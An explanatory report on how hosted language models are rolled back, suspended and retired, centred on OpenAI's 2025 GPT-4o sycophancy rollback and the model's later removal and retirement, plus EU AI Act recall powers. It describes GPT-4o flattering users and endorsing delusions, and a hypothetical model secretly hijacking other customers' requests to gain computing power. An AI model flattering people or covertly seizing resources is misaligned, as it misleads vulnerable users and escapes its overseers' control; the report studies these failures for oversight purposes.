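# Rollbacks and retirements of hosted language models as evidence that deployed AI can be withdrawn

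## What it means to withdraw a hosted model

A language model is software that answers a request by running it through a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets during training. Most people use models without having a copy of the weights, which are stored on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. They reach the model through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests. A model available only this way is called a hosted model, and whoever runs the servers can stop serving it.

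Developers often withdraw hosted models. OpenAI replaced a faulty update of its GPT-4o model with the previous version in April 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic remove older models on a published timetable. Governments have a much shorter record of forcing withdrawals, though in June 2026 a US export control order led Anthropic to disable its Claude Fable 5 model for every customer. Withdrawing a model can mean anything from changing one setting on a server to destroying the weights, so anyone who argues from the many voluntary cases that a state could compel a withdrawal should be clear about which kind they mean.

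### How a hosted model reaches its users

A popular model runs as many copies at once, often on different machines. InfoQ (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it deploys its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Other software surrounds the weights. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists a router that directs requests, classifiers that screen them for safety, and sampling logic that picks each next word from the model's output. Anthropic can change any of this software without changing the weights, and such changes sometimes slightly alter how a model behaves.

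Cloud companies also resell models, so a model retired in one place may still be available elsewhere or to certain customers. Anthropic operates some of the services that offer its models, including its own API and Microsoft Foundry. Partners operate Amazon Bedrock and one of two Google Cloud offerings, and according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, they set their own retirement dates. Anthropic's API stopped serving Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, on 20 April 2026. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* lists the shutdown on Google's platform as 23 August, four months later, with access for existing customers only. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, a model's status can differ between regions, and a customer with a private arrangement with the developer can keep using a model after its official end of life.

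Customers' software requests a model by the name of a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a fixed version, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. An alias is a name that the developer can switch to a different version without any change by the customer. For example, `claude-sonnet-4-5` led to the most recent dated snapshot of that model. (Anthropic has left dates out of its snapshot names since the 4.6 generation, so a name that looks like an alias is now a snapshot.) OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 24 November 2026 the company changed the model behind its alias `chat-latest`, as it regularly does. For anyone using the alias, the old model disappeared that day and no software broke. Customers who name a snapshot keep it until the developer retires it, and then their requests fail.

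### Where a request can stop

When an insurer's software asks Claude to summarise a claim, the request includes the text, the name of a model and a key that identifies the insurer's account. If the named model has been retired, the request fails with error code 404, "not found". Requests can also fail for other reasons. According to Anthropic's *Errors*, the network company Cloudflare rejects requests to the main API above 32 megabytes before they reach Anthropic. Anthropic's own servers can refuse a request because the key is invalid, the account has a billing problem, the key lacks permission for what it asks, the customer has sent too many requests, or the whole service is overloaded. Each of these refusals has its own error code.

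These everyday commercial checks are also how a provider withdraws a model. Cancelling a key cuts off one customer, changing permissions cuts off a group, and removing the model's name from the service cuts off everyone who uses that service. None of this requires visiting a customer or retrieving anything.

A request that passes the checks goes to the router, which may send it somewhere the customer did not intend. InfoQ describes a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August 2025. Users noticed a decline, but two other faults overlapped with this one, so their reports did not point to a single cause. Although the episode was an accident, it suggests that customers may find it hard to tell from the answers alone which part of a service has changed.

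Deliberate redirection is now routine as well. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that classifiers check every request to two of its recent models, and that a narrow set of riskier requests either goes to a less capable model or gets no answer. Business customers can turn on a similar feature with one API setting, which retries a declined request on another model that Anthropic recommends for that type of refusal. The model that takes over is called the fallback model. The insurer's software stops if it receives an error, but keeps running if a fallback model answers, perhaps with worse summaries.

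### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights can take down the download page and delete its own files, but every copy already made will go on working because it doesn't depend on the developer's server. Theft of the weights has the same effect. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes restrictions for models already in use but excludes open models such as Meta's Llama 2 because, it argues, nobody could enforce most of the restrictions on them. Business partners that hold the weights are an intermediate case, and the report advises developers to require them by contract to follow a decision to restrict a model.

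Running a large model for many users takes a lot of hardware, most of which belongs to cloud companies, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that those companies could help find and shut off a harmful deployment even when the model is open. This would not stop someone from running a copy on a private machine. The record of hosted withdrawals is therefore evidence about hosted models only, and it gives little guidance to a state that wants to remove an open one.

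### Kinds of withdrawal

A rollback replaces a new version of a model with the earlier one. Users have a working model throughout, and the developer only needs to have kept the old version ready.

Deprecation is the announcement that a model will be removed on a later date. Until then, the model works as before. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and less for specialised and preview versions, but it reserves the right to move faster if "safety or compliance concerns" require it. This exception lets OpenAI shorten the notice to comply with a government order without breaking its published policy. Retirement, which OpenAI calls a shutdown or sunset, is the planned removal that follows. After that, requests to the model fail or go to another model.

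Suspension makes a model unavailable immediately, but the model may return. Anthropic's published lifecycle stages are active, legacy (still available, but no longer updated), deprecated and retired, with no stage for suspension. In early December 2026, its table listed Fable 5 only as active, although the model had been unavailable to everyone less than six months earlier.

Deleting the weights is the only one of these acts that a developer cannot undo, and retirement does not usually involve it. Anthropic retires models to free computing capacity for new ones, but it has committed to preserving the weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Keeping the weights makes little difference to a customer, but it could matter a good deal to a government that believed a model was dangerous, because the owner could restart the model or a thief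 could steal it.

A withdrawal is voluntary when the developer chooses it and compelled when a government orders it. The technical steps are the same in both cases. The distinction is not always clear, since a company may act before an order it expects or go further than an order requires.

### An early framework for restricting models in use

Full removal is the most extreme of a developer's options. O'Brien, Ee and Williams sorted these options into five groups, drawing on how the cybersecurity industry responds to incidents.

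| Type of restriction | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Users | Block particular people or groups, or serve only an approved list |
| Frequency | Cap the number of requests, outputs, users or applications |
| Capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the text a model can handle at once, stop customers from retraining it, limit how far it acts by itself |
| Uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications, cut off tools such as web browsing, offer narrower versions |
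| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut power to its servers, destroy it and its associated systems, or bar its return until an independent review approves |

A developer can combine these measures. For instance, it might remove a model for the public but keep it running for an approved list of hospitals or outside testers. Withdrawing a model can also mean withdrawing earlier versions if nobody knows whether they share the fault, in which case a rollback would not be a remedy.

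One of the report's invented incidents concerns who has the authority to act. In it, a model secretly diverts other customers' requests to gain computing power for its own task. When more than 3% of answers draw complaints, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a small group of essential users. The security team works out by five in the morning that someone has hijacked the requests. The chief executive is asleep, and the team's leader shuts the model down completely under a plan that the company had already written. O'Brien and colleagues want companies to decide in advance who has this authority, what thresholds trigger action, and which backup systems customers in critical fields would use.

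They also expected companies to hesitate before withdrawing a model, because doing so can break products that customers have built on it and harm the developer's reputation. Revenue from the model stops during the outage, and some customers switch permanently to a competitor. A developer may face legal claims if its contracts promise a certain level of service and do not reserve the right to withdraw a model. Competition makes companies more reluctant, because a cautious company bears the losses from removal while a less cautious one gains its customers, and an open model may soon offer the same dangerous ability anyway. They thought the problem would grow as models spread into more sensitive work, until customers, shareholders and possibly even regulators would press a company to leave a model running.

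The framework dates from September 2023, when there was little experience to draw on. Its main real examples of shutdown are Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft pulled after 16 hours, and Galactica, a science model from Meta that lasted three days. As the authors point out, neither had time to gather users who depended on it. Their list of disincentives is therefore a set of reasonable predictions that later cases can test. The list also concerns companies that withdraw a model by choice. A government order might give a developer a defence against its customers' legal claims, but it would not stop those customers from leaving, and if it named only one company, that company's rivals would gain the business.

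O'Brien and colleagues left open whether regulators could require developers to keep control of their models, and what powers a regulator would need. The European Union has since partly answered the second question.

### Withdrawal and recall in EU law

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between recalling an AI system and withdrawing it. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, defines a recall as any measure aimed at returning a system to its provider, or at "taking out of service or disabling the use of" a system that deployers, roughly its professional users, already have. Withdrawal has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech: any measure to prevent a system in the supply chain from "being made available on the market". The marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows that amendments to the Act in 2026 left both definitions unchanged.

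The distinction between withdrawal and recall suits physical goods, since a faulty toaster in a warehouse and one in a kitchen call for different measures. It nearly disappears with a hosted model, because the provider supplies the model anew with each request, and a single change at the server ends both new supply and existing use. The distinction applies again once users have downloaded the weights, because the provider can stop supplying them but can't recall the copies users already have.

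Both definitions concern AI systems, but the power that matters for language models concerns "general-purpose AI models", which the Act treats separately as something that companies build into systems. *Article 93*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", where this is necessary and appropriate. The Act does not define what recalling a model consists of. The obvious reading is that the definitions for systems also apply to models. A measure against one developer could then also disable the products of every customer that had built on its model, without any finding against those customers.

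The European Commission can enforce a "request" under Article 93 with a fine. *Article 101*, in the Commission's version, sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it says it prefers to start with technical talks with companies and use its formal powers only if talks are not enough. Article 93 also provides for an optional "structured dialogue", in which a provider of one of the most advanced models can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

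A faster route exists on paper. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, allows the Commission to order interim measures, including barring a model from the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act covers. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the provider appears on first examination to have broken the Act. A model that is dangerous but breaks no rule would therefore fall outside this provision. The measures also apply only to the EU market, so a company could comply by cutting off users there and continue serving everyone else.

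### What to compare between cases

A rollback and a government order can both remove a model from a menu but have little else in common. To compare them, one first needs to know who decided: the company alone, the company under pressure, or a state. The time from that decision to the removal shows how fast the removal process works. The time from the first sign of trouble to the decision shows how willing the company was to act, and it can be months even when the removal itself is quick.

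The completeness of a withdrawal depends on which users lost the model, in which countries and on which resellers' platforms, and on whether the weights survived. Notice and the available substitute should be considered together because both determine how well customers can cope. A retirement with six months' warning and a better replacement is weak evidence of how customers would cope with a sudden removal with neither. Duration also matters, since a business may manage without a model for a weekend but not for a month.

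Cost is the hardest to establish, because it falls on the developer, on businesses that build on the model and on individual users, and only some of them publish figures. The last question is whether anyone reversed the withdrawal, and why. If the developer restored the model after repairing a fault, the removal served its purpose. If the developer restored it because users protested or customers threatened to leave, it was able to remove the model but not to keep it offline.

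## The GPT-4o update rolled back in April 2025

GPT-4o became the default model in ChatGPT in May 2024, and OpenAI kept changing it under the same name. By early May 2025 the company had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. It reversed the latest within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and endorsed what they told it, even when it was foolish or dangerous. OpenAI explained the reversal in a short statement on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and followed it on 2 May with *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which gave a timeline and a franker account of the testing.

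### From release to removal

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. In its *Model Release Notes* for that Friday, OpenAI promised better problem-solving in science subjects and a model that would be "more proactive" in conversation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), he also admitted that the model still "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, and promised a fix. Altman therefore knew on the day of release that the model tended to flatter users, though apparently not how strongly.

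Users spent the weekend posting screenshots. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes the model warmly encouraging a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet". VentureBeat (2025) reported that when another user pitched a joke business selling excrement on a stick, the model called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000.

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT adds to every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Altman wrote on Tuesday, in a post reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, that the rollback had started "last night". Free users already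 had the old version back, and he hoped paying users would have it later that day.

OpenAI did not say at what hour on Sunday it concluded that the update was faulty, so the intervals are approximate. The first countermeasure came within a day. Full removal took about two days from that conclusion, including about one day for the rollback. The first people to receive the update had it for up to five days and the last for about four, though the new system prompt softened its manner towards the end. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, but OpenAI did not say in either post-mortem how many of them had talked to the faulty version.

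### How the flattery got in

To update GPT-4o, OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several scoring methods called reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

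The April update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory (ChatGPT's use of earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

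A made-up example shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users would rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings count for a quarter as much as the primary signal, the candid answer has the higher total, 0.925 to 0.825. If they count equally, the flattering answer does, 1.5 to 1.3. The flattering answer moves ahead once the weight on user ratings passes one half, although the primary scores have not changed.

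OpenAI was less sure about the role of memory. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In the days after the release, its staff settled on user feedback as the main cause, according to a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

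Later research gives some reason to doubt that user ratings explain sycophancy in general. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on copies of three small open models, released from each stage of training. Copies trained only on text and example answers scored at least 92% as high as copies of the same models that were also trained on human preferences. The preference stage raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

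This does not refute OpenAI's explanation, which concerns the difference between two versions of one much larger model. A new signal could well have made an already flattering model worse. But this evidence suggests that removing the signal would only return flattery to its earlier level, which is roughly what the rollback did.

### Why testing did not stop the launch

OpenAI had run offline evaluations, which put set questions to a model before any customer sees it. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations that counted towards a launch measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not made this research part of launch review. The gap is surprising because OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its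 models should behave, already included an instruction not to flatter. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

The A/B tests were misleading because they favoured the faulty version. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI tested a handful of candidates this way. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist whom Nolan quotes, guessed at the time that flattery wins a side-by-side comparison but becomes unbearable when every answer contains it. If she was right, collecting more votes of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong choice.

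Before each release, experienced staff talk to the new model in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some of them thought HH felt slightly off. OpenAI says that this hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers worried more about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's manner, had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be accurate if the team was discussing the problem informally and the official review had no place to record it. Managers had to weigh a subjective objection against good test results and happy users, and they chose to launch, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

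In response, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch review and block releases over behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly that models follow the Model Spec. Some updates would go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase. The company admitted that it had not announced the April update properly because it expected users to find the change subtle, and it promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations.

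Nearly all of this concerns what happens before a release. O'Brien and colleagues had urged developers to decide in advance who may withdraw a model and what evidence should trigger a withdrawal, but OpenAI did not promise to do so in either post-mortem. It reacted quickly in April but appears to have improvised. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an impromptu war room at the San Francisco headquarters on the Monday, when the rollback had already been agreed. A government could not assume that another company, or OpenAI on another occasion, would move as fast.

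### Why the update was easy to remove

OpenAI had a working version to restore, which staff called GG. It dated from late March and had served ChatGPT's users for about four weeks, so nobody had to learn a new product. Hardly anyone could have built a habit or a business around the withdrawn update, HH, in under a week.

The rollback also met little opposition, because the company's most vocal users hated the update and had complained about it. It is less certain that most users wanted it gone, given how well HH had done in the A/B tests. Joanne Jang, who led the Model Behavior team, held a question-and-answer session on Reddit just after the rollback. VentureBeat reports that she said some people had appreciated the outgoing, emoji-rich personality and found it useful for brainstorming and design. But they had known that personality only for days, and they still had GPT-4o. When OpenAI removed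 the whole model in August 2025, users who had relied on it for much longer fought to get it back.

The rollback was easy partly because OpenAI chose to remove so little. Altman had blamed "the last couple of" updates for the flattery, which included GG, the March update that OpenAI restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG had also brought gains in mathematics, science and coding, which the company did not want to lose by going back further. It therefore gave hundreds of millions of people a day a version that its chief executive had just described as too sycophantic. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. They do not tie these cases to particular versions, so we cannot tell how much harm a deeper rollback would have prevented. But the choice of GG is evidence about how willing OpenAI was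 to withdraw its models. It withdrew a version that it had little to lose by giving up, but kept one that it valued, although a regulator who objected to sycophancy might well have wanted both gone.

Even this convenient rollback took 24 hours. OpenAI says it took that long to keep the service stable and avoid new faults across its systems, but gives no details. It most likely replaced the many running copies of the model in stages while the others handled traffic, which would fit with free users getting the old version before paying users. If so, 24 hours is how long a careful replacement takes at ChatGPT's scale. Switching a model off could be faster, because the developer would not need to keep anything running in its place.

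The system prompt change took effect sooner because OpenAI could edit the text without changing the weights, but it was a stopgap. Jang called system prompts too blunt a tool for teaching a model something as delicate as how to disagree gracefully. According to The Decoder's summary, Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, said that once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in the weights and an instruction can't simply turn it off. A state that ordered a developer to fix a model immediately would probably get a new prompt first, and would need to decide whether that was enough.

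### What happened to API customers

Both post-mortems are about ChatGPT. Companies that used GPT-4o through the API had different experiences depending on the name their software requested.

Applications that used a dated snapshot were unaffected. The most recent one, `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, predated both the March and April updates, so they had nothing to roll back. The same was true for researchers who worked through the API. A researcher who studied sycophancy in personal advice told VentureBeat that her team had tested a version of GPT-4o from late 2024.

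The other option was the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest`, which OpenAI had offered since August 2024 for customers who wanted whatever model ChatGPT was using. It cost $5 per million input tokens (word fragments), twice the price of ordinary GPT-4o. The programmer and language-model writer Willison (2025) warned in March that building on the alias was risky because it tended to change without notice. If it followed ChatGPT as usual, its customers received HH and then lost it in the rollback.

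The API alias probably did follow the April update, but the record is incomplete. The Decoder reported on 26 April that the alias still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model. OpenAI stated in its entry for the March update that the new version was available under the alias, but it did not mention the API in the April entry or in the notice of the reversal. A business that noticed its software had started gushing that weekend would have had to work out why from news about a consumer app.

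Alias customers also could not keep a version they liked. In March, OpenAI had said it planned to put that month's improvements into a dated model within weeks. It never did, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), and the November 2024 snapshot remained the newest fixed version of GPT-4o. This made the rollback simpler, because there was no dated copy of HH that customers could keep requesting until OpenAI retired it separately.

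Outsiders may also find it hard to check whether a developer has really withdrawn a version. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports on 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5, and describes large differences in behaviour between those held through the API and those held through the ChatGPT interface. An inspector who tested only the API, which is much easier to automate, could be wrong about what people using the app were getting.

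### A fault that users could see

OpenAI learned how serious the problem was from feedback after release, much of it public. Flattery is unusually easy for the public to detect, and doing so takes no special equipment. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how ChatGPT users looked for superlatives, compared answers from different releases, gave the same prompt to rival models, and sometimes pretended to be a second person to see whether the verdict changed. These methods would not reveal that a model had become better at helping someone break into computer networks, and the users who benefited would have no reason to complain.

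Subtler flattery might also have escaped notice. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was so bad at being a sycophant. He expected AI to become more skilful at it.

There were signs of trouble before April 2025. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about the product. Posts about using it for therapy or companionship began to increase soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and the paper's monitoring method could have detected the trend by October, half a year before the rollback. Reddit users are not typical of ChatGPT's users, and the trend concerned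 emotional use of the model over many months, so it could not have revealed a defect in one update. It might have given OpenAI a reason to test for sycophancy before April. OpenAI took weeks to act after the March emails, and the rollback removed only the most recent part of the problem.

A developer's own monitoring can also prompt a rollback. On 6 June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a snapshot of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags, the alerts that filters raise over problematic material. A developer can catch this sort of fault without public complaints because it already counts the relevant events, but in April OpenAI had no comparable measure of flattery.

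An error can last much longer when neither the public nor a monitor catches it quickly. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time on the "Extended" setting. According to OpenAI's notes, the company restored the setting on 4 February, 25 days later.

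## GPT-4o removed, restored and retired, August 2025 to February 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o less than a week after releasing it. In August it removed the whole model, which had been ChatGPT's default for fifteen months, and about a day later its chief executive promised to bring it back. OpenAI removed GPT-4o again in February 2026 and did not reverse the decision. Because the company, app and model were the same both times, comparing the August and February removals can show what changed in between.

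### Removal without notice

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and retired eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, quoted the list from the release notes and pointed out that there was no deprecation period. Once an account received GPT-5, the older models disappeared from its menu, and old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. The API still offered the old models, so software that businesses had built on GPT-4o kept working.

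Some users may have believed OpenAI had assured them that GPT-4o would stay. In *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one customer wrote that the support desk confirmed in writing on 22 June that no existing model would be removed when GPT-5 arrived. This is one person's account, and a support desk's reply is not company policy.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o to make ChatGPT simpler to use. Heath, in *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the removal "definitely wasn't a cost thing". According to Turley, the vast majority of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users only ever used the default model and found the choice of models overwhelming. GPT-5 was meant to make model selection automatic. If Turley was right, most people who used GPT-4o before August did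 so because it was the default.

Complaints filled the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost at once. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* distinguishes people whose way of working had broken from people who felt they had lost someone. One user, whose post received 10,000 upvotes, said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Some of the anger was about a malfunction in GPT-5's "autoswitcher", which decided which version of the model should answer and was down for part of the first day. Altman said the fault had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. Judging by the first day's complaints would therefore overstate how much people minded losing GPT-4o itself.

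### Five days to restore it

On Friday 8 August, Altman and colleagues took questions on Reddit. According to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*, one user compared GPT-5 to something wearing the skin of a dead friend, and Altman replied that OpenAI was "working on something now". Around noon in California, he wrote that GPT-4o would return for ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support it. Platformer dates the promise to Sunday, but Willison recorded it on Friday, minutes after Altman posted it. OpenAI was still rolling out GPT-5 that day, so some users may have heard about GPT-4o's return before they lost access to it.

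GPT-4o was at first available only through a setting called "show legacy models". On 12 August, OpenAI returned it to the standard menu for all paying users, including business and education customers (VentureBeat, *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*). Several other retired models also came back. GPT-4.5 remained limited to the $200-a-month Pro plan because it was expensive to run.

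Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever deprecated GPT-4o. Turley told Heath that users would hear when and how it was going to happen, "just like we do in the API and on our enterprise plans". Neither said how many days' notice users would get.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, who could cancel their subscriptions. For free users, the August removal was permanent.

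It is not clear that OpenAI was losing many of those customers. Turley said that use of ChatGPT had risen since the launch. Altman told reporters at a dinner that Thursday that API revenue had roughly doubled within 48 hours, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. Neither statement rules out that many subscribers cancelled, and OpenAI has not reported cancellations. But the company could restore GPT-4o cheaply, since it still had the weights and was already serving the model through the API. A modest benefit would have been enough to justify restoring it.

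OpenAI also had a safety reason to leave the model off. A week before the launch, in a post that Willison quotes, it had acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It still restored the model to the people most attached to it. O'Brien and colleagues had predicted that dependent customers would press a developer to keep a model running, and OpenAI gave in to such pressure within a day.

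### A partial withdrawal in the autumn

Within two months, OpenAI was withholding GPT-4o from some of the conversations its admirers most valued it for. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Turley said ChatGPT had begun testing a safety router that could send messages on sensitive or emotional topics to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The switch applied only to that message, and ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked. On 3 October, OpenAI began sending messages that showed acute distress to an updated GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected a non-reasoning model such as GPT-4o.

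A subscriber could therefore choose GPT-4o, see its name at the top of the screen and get an answer from a newer model. This restricted GPT-4o far more precisely than removing it, because a person in crisis would get the newer model while a person drafting a short story would lose little. It also made OpenAI rely on software to recognise a crisis from a message, and it angered users who felt the company was overriding their choice.

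On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's leaders answered questions in a livestream, and so many were about GPT-4o that Altman skipped some of them. According to OpenAI's transcript (2025), he said the company had "no plans to sunset 4o", but he would not promise to keep it forever. He also said that the model was not healthy for minors and could make things worse for people in a fragile psychiatric state, and he admitted that the routing had not been OpenAI's best work. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o.

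### The second removal

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. Subscribers had received no notice in August, but the fifteen days they got this time are hard to call plenty, and were far short of the six months in the API policy that Turley had held up as the example to follow. When OpenAI retired two more models from ChatGPT later in 2026, it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

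According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, customers on the business, enterprise and education plans could use GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular job. This gave them 64 days from the announcement, about four times as long as individual subscribers had. OpenAI then moved those custom GPTs to newer models automatically, as it had already done with people's conversations. ChatGPT's voice mode and image generator did not change, because they ran on separate models built on a similar base.

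GPT-4o also remained available through the API, and OpenAI does not plan to remove it until January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). API access was of limited use to someone who missed the ChatGPT version, because even the newest dated snapshot was older than that version.

OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o when it did because it had improved the personality of its newer models in response to the August complaints, and because nearly everyone had moved to GPT-5.2. It reported that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day. It also said that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people used.

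The Wall Street Journal reported a further reason in an article that To Vima republished as *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*. According to people briefed on the decision, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer alternatives. This is compatible with the published reasons, since low usage would make it easier to withdraw a model the company already regarded as a risk. But the public announcement did not mention danger, so someone who read only that would have thought the retirement was routine.

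### What 0.1% of users means

OpenAI did not say what the 0.1% was a percentage of, and journalists arrived at very different user counts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, applied the percentage to an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000. The 800,000 in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* comes from applying it to 800 million weekly users.

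The wording suggests a daily count, since it refers to people choosing the model "each day". But 100 million daily users is too low if the weekly figure of 800 million is right. Each weekly user opened ChatGPT on at least one of the seven days, so the daily average was at least a seventh of 800 million, or about 114 million, and much higher if most people came more than once a week. The number choosing GPT-4o on an average day was therefore between about 114,000 and 800,000.

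More people than that would have lost a model they used. If each of them chose GPT-4o every other day, for instance, the total number of users would be twice the daily count.

The 0.1% figure also understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could choose it, because the total presumably includes free users, who had lost access in August. OpenAI did not say how many daily users paid. If one in ten did, 0.1% of all users would be 1% of those able to select GPT-4o, and if one in twenty did, it would be 2%. The model was also inconvenient to reach, because subscribers had to pick it from a sub-menu for each new chat.

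OpenAI gave low usage as a reason for removing GPT-4o after it had itself changed the default, closed the model to free users and put it in a sub-menu. The 0.1% usage figure is good evidence that by January few people would notice the removal, but poor evidence of how many had liked GPT-4o, because most of its earlier users had never chosen it and most of those who stopped using it did not choose to stop.

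A regulator could use the same method. A developer told to phase out a model over several months could first stop making it the default, and most users would stop using it without deciding to. The few who remained would be unusually attached to it.

### Why the second removal held

The remaining users protested. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that when Altman appeared on a live podcast a week before the removal, a host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 20,000 signatures across more than half a dozen petitions, while *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports over 21,000 for a single petition. Even if every signatory used GPT-4o, 21,000 people would be between 3% and 18% of its daily users. OpenAI had to judge mainly from the volume of complaints at the time, and it went ahead with the removal. Researchers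 have since studied what the protesters wanted.

The most obvious difference from August was that the February retirement affected fewer people. The August change reached everyone who used the default model, including those who didn't care which model it was. By February, users who had merely disliked the disruption had adapted, and those who used the model for work had also dropped out of the protest. Altman had called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on in their work, and companies with custom GPTs now had until April to adjust.

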